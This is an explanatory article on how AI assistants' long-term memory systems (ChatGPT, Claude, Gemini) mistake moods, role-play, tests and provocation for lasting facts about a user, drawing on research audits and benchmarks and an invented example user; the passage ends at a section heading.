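# How much weight an assistant's long-term memory should give to passing moods, role-play, tests and provocation

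## What an assistant remembers about a user, and which messages mislead it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can carry information about a user from one conversation into the next. The underlying language model cannot do this by itself, because it starts each conversation with only the text it is given. The companies that run these assistants therefore add a memory system, which picks statements about the user out of past conversations and gives them to the model in later ones. An assistant's *long-term user model* is everything it keeps between conversations and uses to shape its answers. Each stored statement, such as "is vegetarian", is a *memory entry*.

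An assistant's memory of a user is drawn from what the user types, and a lot of that is poor evidence of what they are like. People complain after a bad day, act out scenes, invent facts to see how the assistant will respond, and say outrageous things for fun. Storing all of this as fact gives the assistant a wrong picture of the user, but discarding everything doubtful also loses facts the user would want it to have.

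Users explicitly request few of the entries in an assistant's memory. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their ChatGPT histories and found an explicit request behind only 84, about 4%. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar share, 4.6%, in 7,051 memory updates from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams searched for phrases like "remember this", so they will have missed some requests worded differently, but hardly enough to change the conclusion. Software selected the other entries without the user confirming that the words were meant as a lasting fact.

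### From conversation to entry to answer

*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a memory system into extraction, updating, retrieval and utilization. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such systems, uses almost the same division and calls the first three steps Capture, Update and Recall. Suppose a user asks for a lasagne recipe and mentions not eating meat.

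1. **Capture.** A model reads the conversation and writes "is vegetarian".
2. **Update.** The system compares the new entry with what it already holds, then adds it, merges it with a duplicate or replaces something out of date.
3. **Recall.** Weeks later, in another conversation, the system fetches the entry.
4. **Answer.** The model reads the entry along with the new question and suggests a mushroom risotto.

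Capture and Update together form the *write stage*, Recall and Answer the *use stage*.

The use stage has a simple formal description, which Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, give as follows. The store for one user is a set of statements in ordinary language:

M = {m₁, m₂, …, mₙ}

When the user asks a new question q, the system joins the two pieces of text and hands the result to the model:

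p = M ‖ q

The model generates its answer from p. The simplest systems, including many deployed ones, put all of M into p every time, so a question about income tax reaches the model with "is vegetarian" attached. More elaborate systems select only some of the entries. Either way, the model receives short declarative sentences, and an entry based on a joke looks the same as one based on a serious statement unless the system has also kept *provenance*, a record of the message, date and setting behind each entry.

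For the write stage, Tao and colleagues define the store after each conversation as the old store plus the captured entries, minus deletions, plus any replacements, with duplicates merged. A conversation that changes nothing of substance leaves the store as it was. A recorded mood can therefore stay in the store after it has passed, because people rarely come back to report that it has ended.

Many errors also arise before the assistant answers, when it builds and searches its memory. When Tao and colleagues gave twenty models the right entries, they answered between 79% and 96% of questions correctly. When the same models had to build and search their own stores, accuracy averaged 48% for the open-weight models and 57% for the proprietary ones.

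### Five messages from one user

Colm, an invented user, is a married software engineer who likes his job most weeks. Over a few months he sends the assistant these five messages.

| What Colm types | The occasion | Entry from a literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm done with engineering" | 1 a.m., after an outage that took him all evening to fix | Wants to leave engineering |
| "I lost the house in the divorce, so now I run cigarettes" | A scene in which he plays a divorced smuggler | Is divorced |
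| "I'm a physicist, so skip the basics" | He is testing whether the explanations change | Is a physicist |
| "Anyone who fails a history exam should lose the vote" | He wants to see how the assistant reacts | Opposes universal suffrage |
| "Somewhere near the station, and no peanuts, I'm allergic" | He needs a restaurant for a team lunch | Is allergic to peanuts |

Only the last entry belongs in memory as written. The other four are misleading for two reasons that are often confused in discussions of memory.

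The 1 a.m. message comes from a *mood*, a feeling that colours what someone writes for a few hours or days. Colm means it. He is describing a *state*, how he is on one occasion, and the literal entry turns it into a *trait*, something that stays the same across occasions. A sincere message that reflects the moment in this way is a *transient signal*. (It could also be the first sign of a real change of career. One message cannot settle that.)

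Zaman and Hoque describe the same problem in health matters, where a passing question about symptoms became an entry saying that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They give examples but do not count how often this happens. Dash and colleagues reach the more reassuring conclusion that ChatGPT's memory tends to record durable matters, because 73% of entries with psychological content recorded a desire and only 14% an emotion. But they judged durability by the type of entry, without checking whether the thing lasted. "Wants to leave engineering" would have counted as durable because it is a desire.

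### What makes a message insincere

The smuggler, the physicist and the remark about voting have a different fault, which philosophers of language can describe precisely using the rules for assertion, the act of claiming that something is so. *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (Searle, 1975) gives four rules: the speaker commits himself to the truth of what he says, must be able to give reasons for it, must not be stating what is already obvious to both sides, and commits himself to believing it. The last is the *sincerity rule*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) quotes Searle's earlier, shorter version, "S believes p", where S is the speaker and p is the thing said.

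A message is an *insincere signal* when the user does not sincerely assert its literal content. The term is not a criticism, since a man playing a smuggler need not be deceiving anyone. Colm's 1 a.m. message is sincere, but his other three doubtful messages are insincere signals in different ways.

In *role-play* the user speaks as a character. Searle treats fiction as pretended assertion and distinguishes two senses of pretending. Someone might pretend to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service, or as part of a game of charades. Colm plays the smuggler in the second sense. A shared convention suspends the rules of assertion while the scene lasts, so Colm has claimed nothing about his marriage.

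*Testing* means typing something to learn how the assistant behaves. Some tests are plain questions, but the physicist claim is closer to fooling the Secret Service. Colm does make an assertion, but he breaks the sincerity rule. An insincere assertion is still an assertion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its discussion of lying. As with the smuggler, the words give a memory system no reason to believe that Colm studied physics.

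*Provocation* is saying something to get a reaction. It is the least clear-cut of the three, because people who provoke often half believe what they say, or believe a milder version. Colm, for example, may well think that voters should know more history.

None of this is visible in the sentence itself. Searle argues that only the author's intention makes a text fiction, not any property of its grammar or meaning. "I lost the house in the divorce" could just as well open a request for legal advice. With role-play, the lines that set up the scene often appear earlier in the conversation. A test claim usually has no such context, since the test works only if the assistant cannot tell it is being tested.

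So checking an entry against the user's words offers little protection. Dash and colleagues had a model rate how well each entry followed from what the user had written, and it rated 77% of entries as directly stated or fairly paraphrased. That is good evidence that ChatGPT does not often make things up about its users. But the model would also give "is divorced" a high rating if it treated the smuggler's line as a fact about the user.

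An assistant should not discard everything a user types during a scene, because some of it may be serious. Searle points out that fiction contains serious statements too. Conan Doyle refers to the real London, and the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* is, in Searle's view, Tolstoy's own claim about families. Colm could likewise mention his allergy halfway through the smuggler's dinner. An insincere message is also still something the user did, so "enjoys acting out crime stories" may be a good memory entry even though "is divorced", taken from the same scene, would be a bad one.

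The two faults also need different fixes. Adding a date can keep a memory of a passing mood or state accurate, since "was exhausted after an outage in March" will stay true. Colm's claim to be a physicist is false whatever its date, but recording the setting could help, for instance by noting that he said it while trying out the assistant.

Two research systems each address one fault and neglect the other. The capture instructions in *HERO* (2026) separate one-time events, passing states such as "User is currently feeling anxious about exams", and stable traits. An assistant needs that distinction to handle Colm's 1 a.m. message. But the same instructions tell the model to turn dialogue into objective facts and leave out phrases like "User said that", which removes wording that could have marked a doubtful claim as only something the user said. By contrast, one set of instructions tested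 in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) requires the model to keep what the user stated or decided apart from what an assistant suggested, what a third party reported, and what remained hypothetical or unendorsed. It also tells the model to omit "transient process details", but it has no separate category for moods.

### Two close cases

Some messages, such as *hypothetical questions*, can mislead a memory system even when the user is sincere and the matter is not short-lived. If Colm asks what tax he would owe if he sold his flat, he has said nothing about his plans. A memory entry that reads "is selling his flat" would be an *over-inference*, a claim that goes beyond what the user's messages support.

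The other is a *request on someone else's behalf*. Colm asks for exercises for a bad hip, but may never say that the hip is his father's. The fact may be true and lasting, but it is about another person. Dash and colleagues report a user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" and received the entry "User likes Nirvana." The entry is probably right, but the request would have read the same from someone making a playlist for a friend. The instructions in *When Memory Becomes Authority* deal directly with hypotheticals but help less here, because they track who supplied a piece of information and not whom it describes.

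### False writes and missed writes

A system makes a *false write* when it stores as a lasting fact something the user did not mean, or something that was true only for a moment. It makes a *missed write* when it fails to store something true, lasting and useful that the user revealed. If a system stores all five of Colm's messages literally, it makes four false writes. If it stores only what he has said on several occasions, it avoids those four but misses the allergy.

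The reason is that the allergy looks much like the rest. Colm mentioned it once, briefly, while asking for something else, and did not ask the assistant to remember it. Most simple reasons to distrust "I'm a physicist" apply equally to "I'm allergic". As long as a system cannot tell the two apart, any rule strict enough to exclude one will tend to exclude the other.

The strictest policy is to have no memory at all. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) reports that switching memory off reduced misleading answers to zero, but also reduced the use of the user's real preferences to 2%. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the decision to store as an explicit trade-off between precision (the share of stored entries that are right) and recall (the share of right entries that get stored).

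Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, measured how many true facts a memory filter loses while keeping false ones out. Their filter has a model rate five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source text supports a candidate entry, and stores the entry if the average is at least 0.7. One test used long conversations and 50 true facts, each paired with a version that had one detail wrong. Their percentages imply that the filter rejected 35 of the wrong versions but also 21 of the true facts, mostly ones that speakers had implied or spread over many turns.

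The trade-off between keeping out wrong entries and losing true ones depends on the judge. With a stronger model as the judge, the same filter kept out 42 wrong versions and lost only 16 true facts, so better judgement can reduce both errors at once. For a given judge, a stricter threshold lets in fewer wrong entries but loses more true ones. The filter catches only entries that the available text fails to support, so it would miss Colm's "is a physicist", which the text does support.

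Assistants often fail to store things they should remember, even without a strict filter. In tests by Tao and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score at Capture, but it found only 24% of the entries on a human-verified list, and about 28% of what it stored matched nothing on the list. The list was demanding because it included lessons about how the assistant should work with that user as well as facts about the user.

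How strict an assistant should be about what it stores depends on the harm done by storing something false and by missing something true. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that one bad write can pollute a store for many steps, and that a medical assistant must not miss a drug allergy, whereas a casual chat assistant can tolerate gaps. Colm's messages show that both situations can arise within a single user's store. He may get some explanations that are too technical if the assistant wrongly records that he is a physicist, but he could end up in hospital if it fails to record that he is allergic to peanuts. This is a reason to require less evidence for storing the allergy than for storing the profession.

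## How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini build their picture of a user

Claude takes notes about the user during a conversation. ChatGPT mostly works through old conversations in the background, and Gemini can also search the user's email and photos while it prepares an answer. These differences affect how much of the surrounding conversation each system has access to when it draws a conclusion from a line like Colm's "I lost the house in the divorce".

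### ChatGPT: from a list of sentences to a written profile

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's first memory feature, *saved memories*, in April 2024. The model talking with the user could add a sentence to a list by calling a tool that appears in the logs as "bio". *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of its newest system, describes saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, a news report in The Decoder, states that the 2024 feature saved information only when users gave such commands. That claim is inconsistent with the logs, since the entries in which Dash and colleagues found so few explicit requests came from this same tool.

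The list went out of date. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes two entries that OpenAI gave as an example of a contradiction, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Both can be true, since the training is a plan that lasts for months and the sprain is a state that lasts for weeks. They seem to clash only because neither entry includes a date or indicates how long it will hold.

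In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads the user's chat history, and called it *dreaming*. At first this supplemented the list. On June 4, 2026 OpenAI began moving users to a larger version that can stand on its own, starting with paying subscribers in the United States. It works roughly like this:

1. The user chats as usual and need not ask ChatGPT to remember anything.
2. In the background, the process goes over many conversations and combines what it finds. According to The Decoder, the result is a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.
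3. The process revises the profile as time passes. "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".
4. When the user asks a question, ChatGPT looks for personal context if that seems likely to improve the answer.

ChatGPT can consult more than the profile in the last step. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Some users can still switch back to the old list. Those who stay with the new system see a summary that may leave out details ChatGPT can use. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* notes that the system also keeps inferences and revises them without telling the user, which makes the record harder to audit.

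Background synthesis could help with Colm's messages because a process that reads whole conversations can take into account the lines that set up the smuggler scene and his mention of his wife the following week. But a profile written as prose can also combine two errors into one story. "Since his divorce, Colm has been thinking of leaving engineering" is more convincing than either false entry alone, and a reader of the profile could not tell that it came from a game and a bad night.

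### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI has a test for each of its three goals for memory: to carry useful context forward, to follow the user's preferences and constraints, and to stay current as time passes.

The test for the first goal uses questions the model can answer well only by recalling a fact about the user. OpenAI's example is a photographer who asks what to buy for underwater flash photography without naming the camera. The second test checks whether the model follows the user's preferences, for example by giving a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas vegetarian ones. The third uses questions whose right answer changes with time. A user who has returned home from Singapore and wants a takeaway tonight should not get a list of restaurants in Singapore.

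According to The Decoder, OpenAI's score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new one. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

Each of these tests starts with something true about the user and checks whether the answer uses it properly. They can reveal that the system failed to store a fact, or stored it and failed to use it. As OpenAI describes them, none includes a joke, a line of role-play or a mood that the system should have kept out of the profile, so a system that recorded the smuggler's divorce could still score well on all three.

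The test for staying current comes closest to addressing transient signals, but it covers the easier part of the problem. A trip has an end date, after which "is in Singapore" is no longer true, but Colm's disgust with engineering at 1 a.m. has no such date. The process could record it as something he said one night in March, but none of OpenAI's published examples shows how it treats a feeling.

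One of those examples does show how firmly ChatGPT can apply what it remembers. OpenAI describes a traveller who prefers hotels with strong air conditioning. The sample answer treats this preference as a "hard gate" for choosing a hotel and includes the words "your requirement is unusually strict". The stored wording may have been stronger than OpenAI's description, but the answer doesn't show whether the requirement came from years of careful hotel searches or from one complaint on a hot night.

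### Claude: notes written during the chat

Anthropic's earlier memory system for Claude summarised conversations after they ended and updated the summary every 24 hours. A small number of business customers still use it. For everyone else, Claude now writes short, single-topic files during the conversation, as Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date.

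A system that saves memories during a chat may record a claim that later turns out to be insincere. Suppose Colm says in his second message that he is a physicist, then admits in his ninth that he only wanted to see whether the explanations would change. A system that waits until the end of the chat can read both messages first, while one that has already saved "is a physicist" must go back and remove it. Claude may well do so, since it can update memory during a chat, but Anthropic does not say whether Claude rechecks recent entries for this purpose.

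On paid plans, Claude also has a separate search function for past chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that it retrieves relevant material from earlier conversations and links back to them. A search that returns the smuggler scene may also return its opening lines, while a topic file with the entry "is divorced" contains only Claude's conclusion.

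Each *project*, a workspace for related chats, has its own memory. In a project, Claude uses that project's memory and the user's general memory, but not the memory of other projects. By default, Claude can also use a project's memory in ordinary chats outside it. Someone writing a crime novel could keep the characters in one project, but would have to change a setting to keep that project fully separate from ordinary chats.

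Anthropic's clearest rule about what to leave out concerns sensitive subjects. Unless the user opts in, Claude does not store topics such as health, race, religion, politics or gender identity. Here is how that rule would apply to the literal entries from Colm's five messages, going by Anthropic's published categories and not by a test of Claude:

| Literal entry | Subject | Claude's default rule | Does it belong in memory? |
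|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to leave engineering | Work | Allows it | No |
| Is divorced | Relationships | Probably allows it | No |
| Is a physicist | Work | Allows it | No |
| Opposes universal suffrage | Politics | Excludes it | No |
| Is allergic to peanuts | Health | Excludes it | Yes |

The rule keeps out one of the four misleading entries, but also the only correct one. There are good privacy reasons for it. Claude also shows a notice the first time it declines to save something sensitive, so Colm would learn that he can opt in. Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of why someone might. But opting in admits both health and politics, so the remark about voting could be saved along with the allergy, because the filter sorts messages by subject and not by whether the user meant them.

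Claude does not save some information to memory, including criminal history and government identity numbers, even when the user asks it to. In the smuggler's line, that rule might stop Claude from saving "runs cigarettes" but not the divorce.

### Gemini: conclusions from email, photos and purchases

Google's Gemini can use much more than conversations. In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that connects Gemini to the user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. The main technical difficulty, according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), is that a person's email and photos often add up to many times the million tokens (words or pieces of words) that Gemini 3, the model of the time, could take in at once. Google's solution, *context packing*, finds the relevant pieces and condenses them for the model.

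When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on their next trip, Gemini searches recent email for the booking, infers the user's tastes from earlier restaurant reservations, and can add material from past chats, searches and YouTube history before making a recommendation. Much of its picture of the user therefore forms at the use stage. Gemini can act on a preference for sushi without a stored entry that reads "likes sushi", because it can infer the preference again from the same reservations.

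Gemini keeps written memories too. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example of a request to save something. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the content Gemini generates. In November 2026 Google began showing users a summary of what Gemini remembers. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the summary covers background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and comes with a history of changes. Google officially offers it only to paying adult users in the United States, though Keverenge also found it on a free account elsewhere.

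9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reports that Gemini's voice mode can now use memories of past chats. Google's *Make the switch* explains that users can also have a competing assistant write a summary of them, which they then paste into Gemini. If that summary calls Colm divorced, Gemini receives the claim without the scene it came from.

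Google has published a list of Personal Intelligence's known mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic offer nothing comparable in their descriptions of memory. The first mistake on the list is relying too heavily on one fact about the user, which Venkatachary calls "tunnel vision". A fan of coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary full of coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up asks about socks and gets suggestions only for running socks. In both cases the stored fact is correct but gets too much weight, so accurate storage would not have prevented the mistake.

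Other items involve wrongly inferring what someone is like from what they did. A receipt for heavy metal tickets can make a user look like a fan when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother. Gemini may recommend the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day. A shared household account can make one person's taste in videos look like another's. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) adds that Gemini might conclude from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that a parent loves golf, when the parent is there because of a son.

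The golf example shows why trusting only what comes up repeatedly would not solve the whole problem. One explanation, the son, accounts for all of the hundreds of photos, so the three-hundredth adds almost nothing to the first. The same goes for role-play. If Colm returned to his smuggler every evening for a month, he would mention a divorce many times, but every mention would come from the same game.

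Venkatachary also warns that Gemini can miss major changes in a person's life, and might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. This is the reverse of Colm's case. If Google made Gemini slower to record the end of a marriage, a false entry about Colm would be less likely, but users who really had divorced would get more of those suggestions.

Google's list also includes mixed-up dates, misread family relationships and gaps in what the system retrieves, but it leaves out words that users type without meaning them. In almost all its examples, the system misinterprets genuine evidence from purchases, photos, email or real events.

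### What ChatGPT has stored about real users

The best evidence of what a memory system has actually stored is the audit by Dash and colleagues, since company descriptions only show how such a system should work. They recruited 80 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations. The participants used their right under the GDPR, the European data protection law, to obtain a copy of their data, and donated it to the researchers.

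The exported logs record every use of the "bio" tool. The researchers searched for the confirmation that the tool returns after a change, then traced each one back to the sentence ChatGPT had written and the user message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 participants. The conversations involved had 22,971 user messages, or roughly one entry for every eleven messages.

The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label what the entries contained. It labeled 52% of them as having psychological content, meaning statements about what the user felt, wanted, intended, believed, knew or perceived. Nearly every participant who had entries had at least one with such content. Human annotators agreed with the model's labels 93% of the time on average.

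About 20% of the psychological entries, or about a tenth of all entries (some 200 sentences), recorded emotions or perceptions, which the researchers regard as relatively short-lived. One of them was "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". This may describe a lasting difficulty or a bad month, and the entry has no date to help a later reader decide which.

An entry labelled as a perception, like one labelled as a desire, may record something brief or lasting. The audit's example of a perception is a user who finds that marijuana helps them slow down and not rush through tasks, which could stay true for years. So the share of entries that recorded a passing state could be higher or lower than 20%.

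OpenAI instructed GPT-5 not to store short-lived facts, trivial details or sensitive information unless the user asks, according to a leaked copy of the instructions cited by Dash and colleagues. The audit gives some reason to doubt how closely ChatGPT followed the part about sensitive information. About 7% of entries, or roughly 140, contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health. The researchers detected only 84 explicit requests to store anything, so even if all of them concerned sensitive subjects, more than 50 sensitive entries would be unrequested. These counts are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data. Some entries may also be older than the leaked instructions.

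### Why matching the user's words is not enough

The audit's most reassuring figure is that 84% of memories were "directly grounded" in what the user had said. The researchers' definition makes it less reassuring. For a memory entry *e* and a comparison text *c*, they calculated

overlap(e, c) = (number of words in e that also occur in c) ÷ (number of words in e)

and averaged the result over all entries. The 84% is thus an average share of matching words, and it applies when *c* is the user's whole history, including earlier memory entries. With only the message that triggered the entry, the average was 47%. It rose to 63% with the user's previous messages from the same conversation, and to 70% with earlier memories from that conversation as well. Part of the rise probably reflects real use of context. But a longer text also contains more words that match by chance, and an entry that repeats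 an old mistake from memory counts as well grounded.

A high overlap does not show that the user meant the words, and a false entry can even score higher than a true one. If a system turns Colm's smuggler line into "User lost the house in the divorce", six of the seven words occur in his message, an overlap of 86%. Colm mentioned his real allergy in the words "no peanuts, I'm allergic". The entry "User is allergic to peanuts" shares only two of its five words with that message, an overlap of 40%. The false entry scores higher because the system kept more of Colm's wording.

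Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, and it could recognise paraphrases. Apart from the entries it counted as stated or paraphrased, it rated 14% of all entries as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. But it was not instructed to check whether the user was speaking as themselves.

In one of the audit's examples, a participant wrote about having "reverted the senate's ability to dissolve the house in this model", apparently while designing a fictional or simulated government. ChatGPT stored that the user had done this "in their model", and the judge gave the entry the top score. The entry deserved that score only because it included the words "in their model". Without them, it would mean that the user had changed a real constitution, but its word overlap would hardly change.

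In the other example, someone asked ChatGPT to change a person's occupation to "something more interesting" than travel writer and photographer. ChatGPT invented a job and stored in the user's memory that the person's occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand", although the request reads like work on a fictional character. The judge rated this entry as weakly supported because the user had never mentioned the new job. If the user had chosen the job, the entry would have matched the conversation closely even though it described a fictional person.

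The audit covers saved memories, not the newer dreaming system. Its method would be hard to repeat there because it traces each entry to one message, and a profile combined from many conversations has no single source message. In one of the audit's experiments, open models trained to imitate ChatGPT's choice of memories extracted a memory from every user message, including the great majority from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of memories with psychological content rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%. Because these models were imitations, the result is weak evidence of what dreaming actually records, but it suggests that a system that reads everything will find at least as many feelings and wishes to record.

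### What the companies do not disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not explain how their memory systems treat jokes, role-play, tests or provocation. OpenAI states that ChatGPT decides which information is relevant. Anthropic lists the subjects that Claude remembers and leaves out, and mentions safeguards and evaluations without describing them. Google explains how Gemini finds personal information and where it misreads it. These accounts mostly concern relevance, privacy and age, and a remark can meet all three criteria even if the user didn't mean it.

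The products may handle role-play better than the companies' silence about it suggests. Current models can often recognise a scene when given its opening lines, and a company might have trained its memory system to ignore such scenes without announcing it. But the published material does not show whether the part of the system that writes memory receives the whole conversation, can mark a statement as fictional, or keeps a record of the setting. None of the companies has published how often its product saves false memories, such as recording a character's divorce as the user's own.

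For now, the surest way for users to keep something out of memory is to use a temporary or incognito chat, which all three products offer. This works for planned role-play, but it does little for a joke in the middle of an ordinary conversation or a message typed in anger, because few people would stop to switch chats first.

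## Recognising jokes, role-play, tests and provocation

A sentence alone rarely shows whether Colm means it, so a memory system has to look for clues, mostly in the rest of the conversation and in what it has already stored about him.

### Five cues

The strongest cue is an *explicit frame*, such as "Let's play a scene where I'm a smuggler and you're the customs officer". It applies to everything that follows until the scene ends. But players rarely announce that they have finished, so if Colm mentions the divorce forty messages later, the scene may already be over. He might also step out of the scene to ask about a real train and then return to it. A system that relies on the frame has to keep track of the opening line and detect each exit.

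An assistant can recognise *literal falsity* and *exaggeration* without earlier context. General knowledge is enough to see that someone who types "my boss is a vampire" is complaining about a boss. These cues fail when a false claim is plausible, such as "I'm divorced" or "I'm a physicist". They can also mislead, because "I haven't slept for two days" sounds exaggerated but is sometimes true.

Another cue is *conflict with existing memory*. If Colm is recorded as a married software engineer, both the divorce and the physics should raise doubts. The new statement may be false, the old entry may be false, or Colm's life may have changed. It helps to consider how quickly such a change could happen, since a marriage can end between two conversations but an engineer can't become a physicist in a week.

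A *sudden shift of register* is weaker evidence. Colm usually types short technical questions, so a long paragraph with stage directions between asterisks suggests that he is playing a part. But anger, tiredness or alcohol would also change how he writes, and then he might mean what he says. Someone testing the assistant may not change register at all.

Tests are easier to spot when a user repeats a prompt with variations. Suppose Colm asks for an explanation of entropy three times, first as a physicist, then as a nurse, then as a ten-year-old. Each claim is believable alone, but they can't all be true. Someone unhappy with an answer tends to reword the question, while someone testing the assistant keeps the question and changes who they claim to be. By the time this pattern is clear, a system that saves entries during the chat may already have stored that Colm is a physicist.

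### DyadMem's rule on non-literal language

A system that recognises a joke still needs a rule for what to store. For DyadMem, Tao and colleagues wrote instructions for deciding which entries a good memory system should capture. These forbid storing the literal content of obvious jokes, venting, sarcasm, hyperbole or metaphor as any kind of long-term memory. The examples given are "my son is such a pig", "my boss is a vampire" and "this junk laptop should be smashed". The system must not store the first as a fact about the son, or any of the three as a lasting trait of the user.

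If a remark reveals a real attitude, even if it isn't meant literally, the instructions normally allow an *episode*, a record of something that happened, such as "the user is frustrated with their son's recent behavior". The attitude can become a long-term entry only if the user separately says something explicit and lasting about it. According to the instructions, joking lines "are not worthless" and "one emotion is not a personality".

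This works well for figures of speech, but the list does not mention role-play or tests, and other parts of the instructions favour storing them. Explicit self-descriptions are strong candidates even if the user makes them only once. Annotators must also check that an entry would still hold if every other message were deleted. A role-play line such as "I lost the house in the divorce" passes that check because the deleted messages include the ones that set up the scene. Annotators may use earlier messages to understand a line, so a careful annotator could still leave the divorce out.

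The physicist claim is harder, since nothing before it shows that Colm is testing. If he admits seven messages later that he was, the instructions forbid using the admission to change the entry made from the earlier message. There is a good reason for this rule, because if a user suspects a flat battery on Monday and a mechanic confirms it on Friday, Monday's entry should still record only a suspicion. But the rule also means that "is a physicist" enters the store and stays there until the Update step removes it.

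### How well models detect sarcasm

A rule about jokes works only as well as the model can recognise them. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 low-cost models in September 2025 on 1,000 synthetic posts about academic research. The ten best models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99.8% of posts. On the part of the test with equal numbers of each type of post, the average model recognised 52% of sarcastic posts, compared with at least 93% for every other type.

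One sarcastic post gushed over a mindfulness trial that had raised exam marks by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 of the 59 models detected the sarcasm, and the others labelled the post as genuine praise. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough for an ordinary home computer, detected the sarcasm in 4% of a set of especially subtle posts. These results matter for memory because using a large model to read every conversation is expensive, which gives companies a reason to use a small one.

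Some small models make the opposite mistake and label sincere lines as sarcastic. *MuVaC* (2026), which introduces a system for understanding sarcasm in dialogue, includes results for Llama 3.1 8B on the standard MUStARD++ dataset. The model caught 99% of the sarcastic lines, but only half of the lines it labelled sarcastic actually were. While missing sarcasm would cause a memory system to make false writes, this mistake would cause missed writes, because the system would dismiss sincere statements as jokes.

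The best scores in Haman's study are close to perfect partly because of how he chose the posts. He kept a post only if three leading models gave it the same label, which removed the doubtful cases. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Really Didn't Get That?*, instead looked for comments that are easy to misread. They built 4,735 multiple-choice questions from Chinese social media about the role a playful or indirect comment played in its conversation. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 69% on questions that other models had drafted, and the best reached 81%. People answered 91% of a random sample correctly.

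Context made most of the difference. When the models saw only the comment and the question, their average fell to 30%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Hong and colleagues also tested three of the models with one part of the context removed at a time. Removing the material from the original post lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points, while removing the message that the comment directly replied to lowered it by only about 1 point. The start of the thread was more useful in these conversations than the line just before the comment, as it would be in Colm's smuggler scene, so a memory system that reads only the last few messages could miss the most important one.

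### Keeping track of a fiction

Even a model that has understood the opening of a scene may lose track of it later. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested models as narrators of long interactive stories, and the most common failure was contradicting established facts. For example, a character standing on a bridge would turn up in a doorway with no explanation. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, quote a role-player who writes a summary every four messages because the chatbot forgets the plot. Forgetting that a story is fiction is a different mistake, but it also involves losing information from earlier in the conversation.

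Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked at what happens inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in those numbers that separates true answers from false ones. The team, from Google DeepMind, trained a simple classifier to find this direction, mainly in the open model Gemma 3 27B. They then used it to score both possible answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. If φ(q, a) is the score for answer *a* to question *q*, with a⁺ the true answer and a⁻ the false one, their measure is

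margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

added up over all the questions. A positive margin means that the model represents the true answers as more factual. A negative margin means that it has them the wrong way round.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day". The margin shrank and then turned negative, perhaps only because the classifier was detecting which answer the model was supposed to give. To prevent this, they retrained the classifier with opposite-day examples included. Then they replayed a role-play in which a chatbot talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin still turned negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, but hardly moved for general science questions.

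The reversal also occurred when a different model had written the conversation, but it was much weaker when the model read a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be taking on a role cued by the conversation. If so, the reversal is part of playing that role and does not necessarily mean that the model is confused.

This could still affect memory. A model that takes notes while playing along with the smuggler scene, as Claude might, could be more affected than a separate process that receives the same conversation as a document labelled as role-play. This is a guess, because the experiments did not cover facts about users, but developers could test it easily.

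### What an invented scene does reveal

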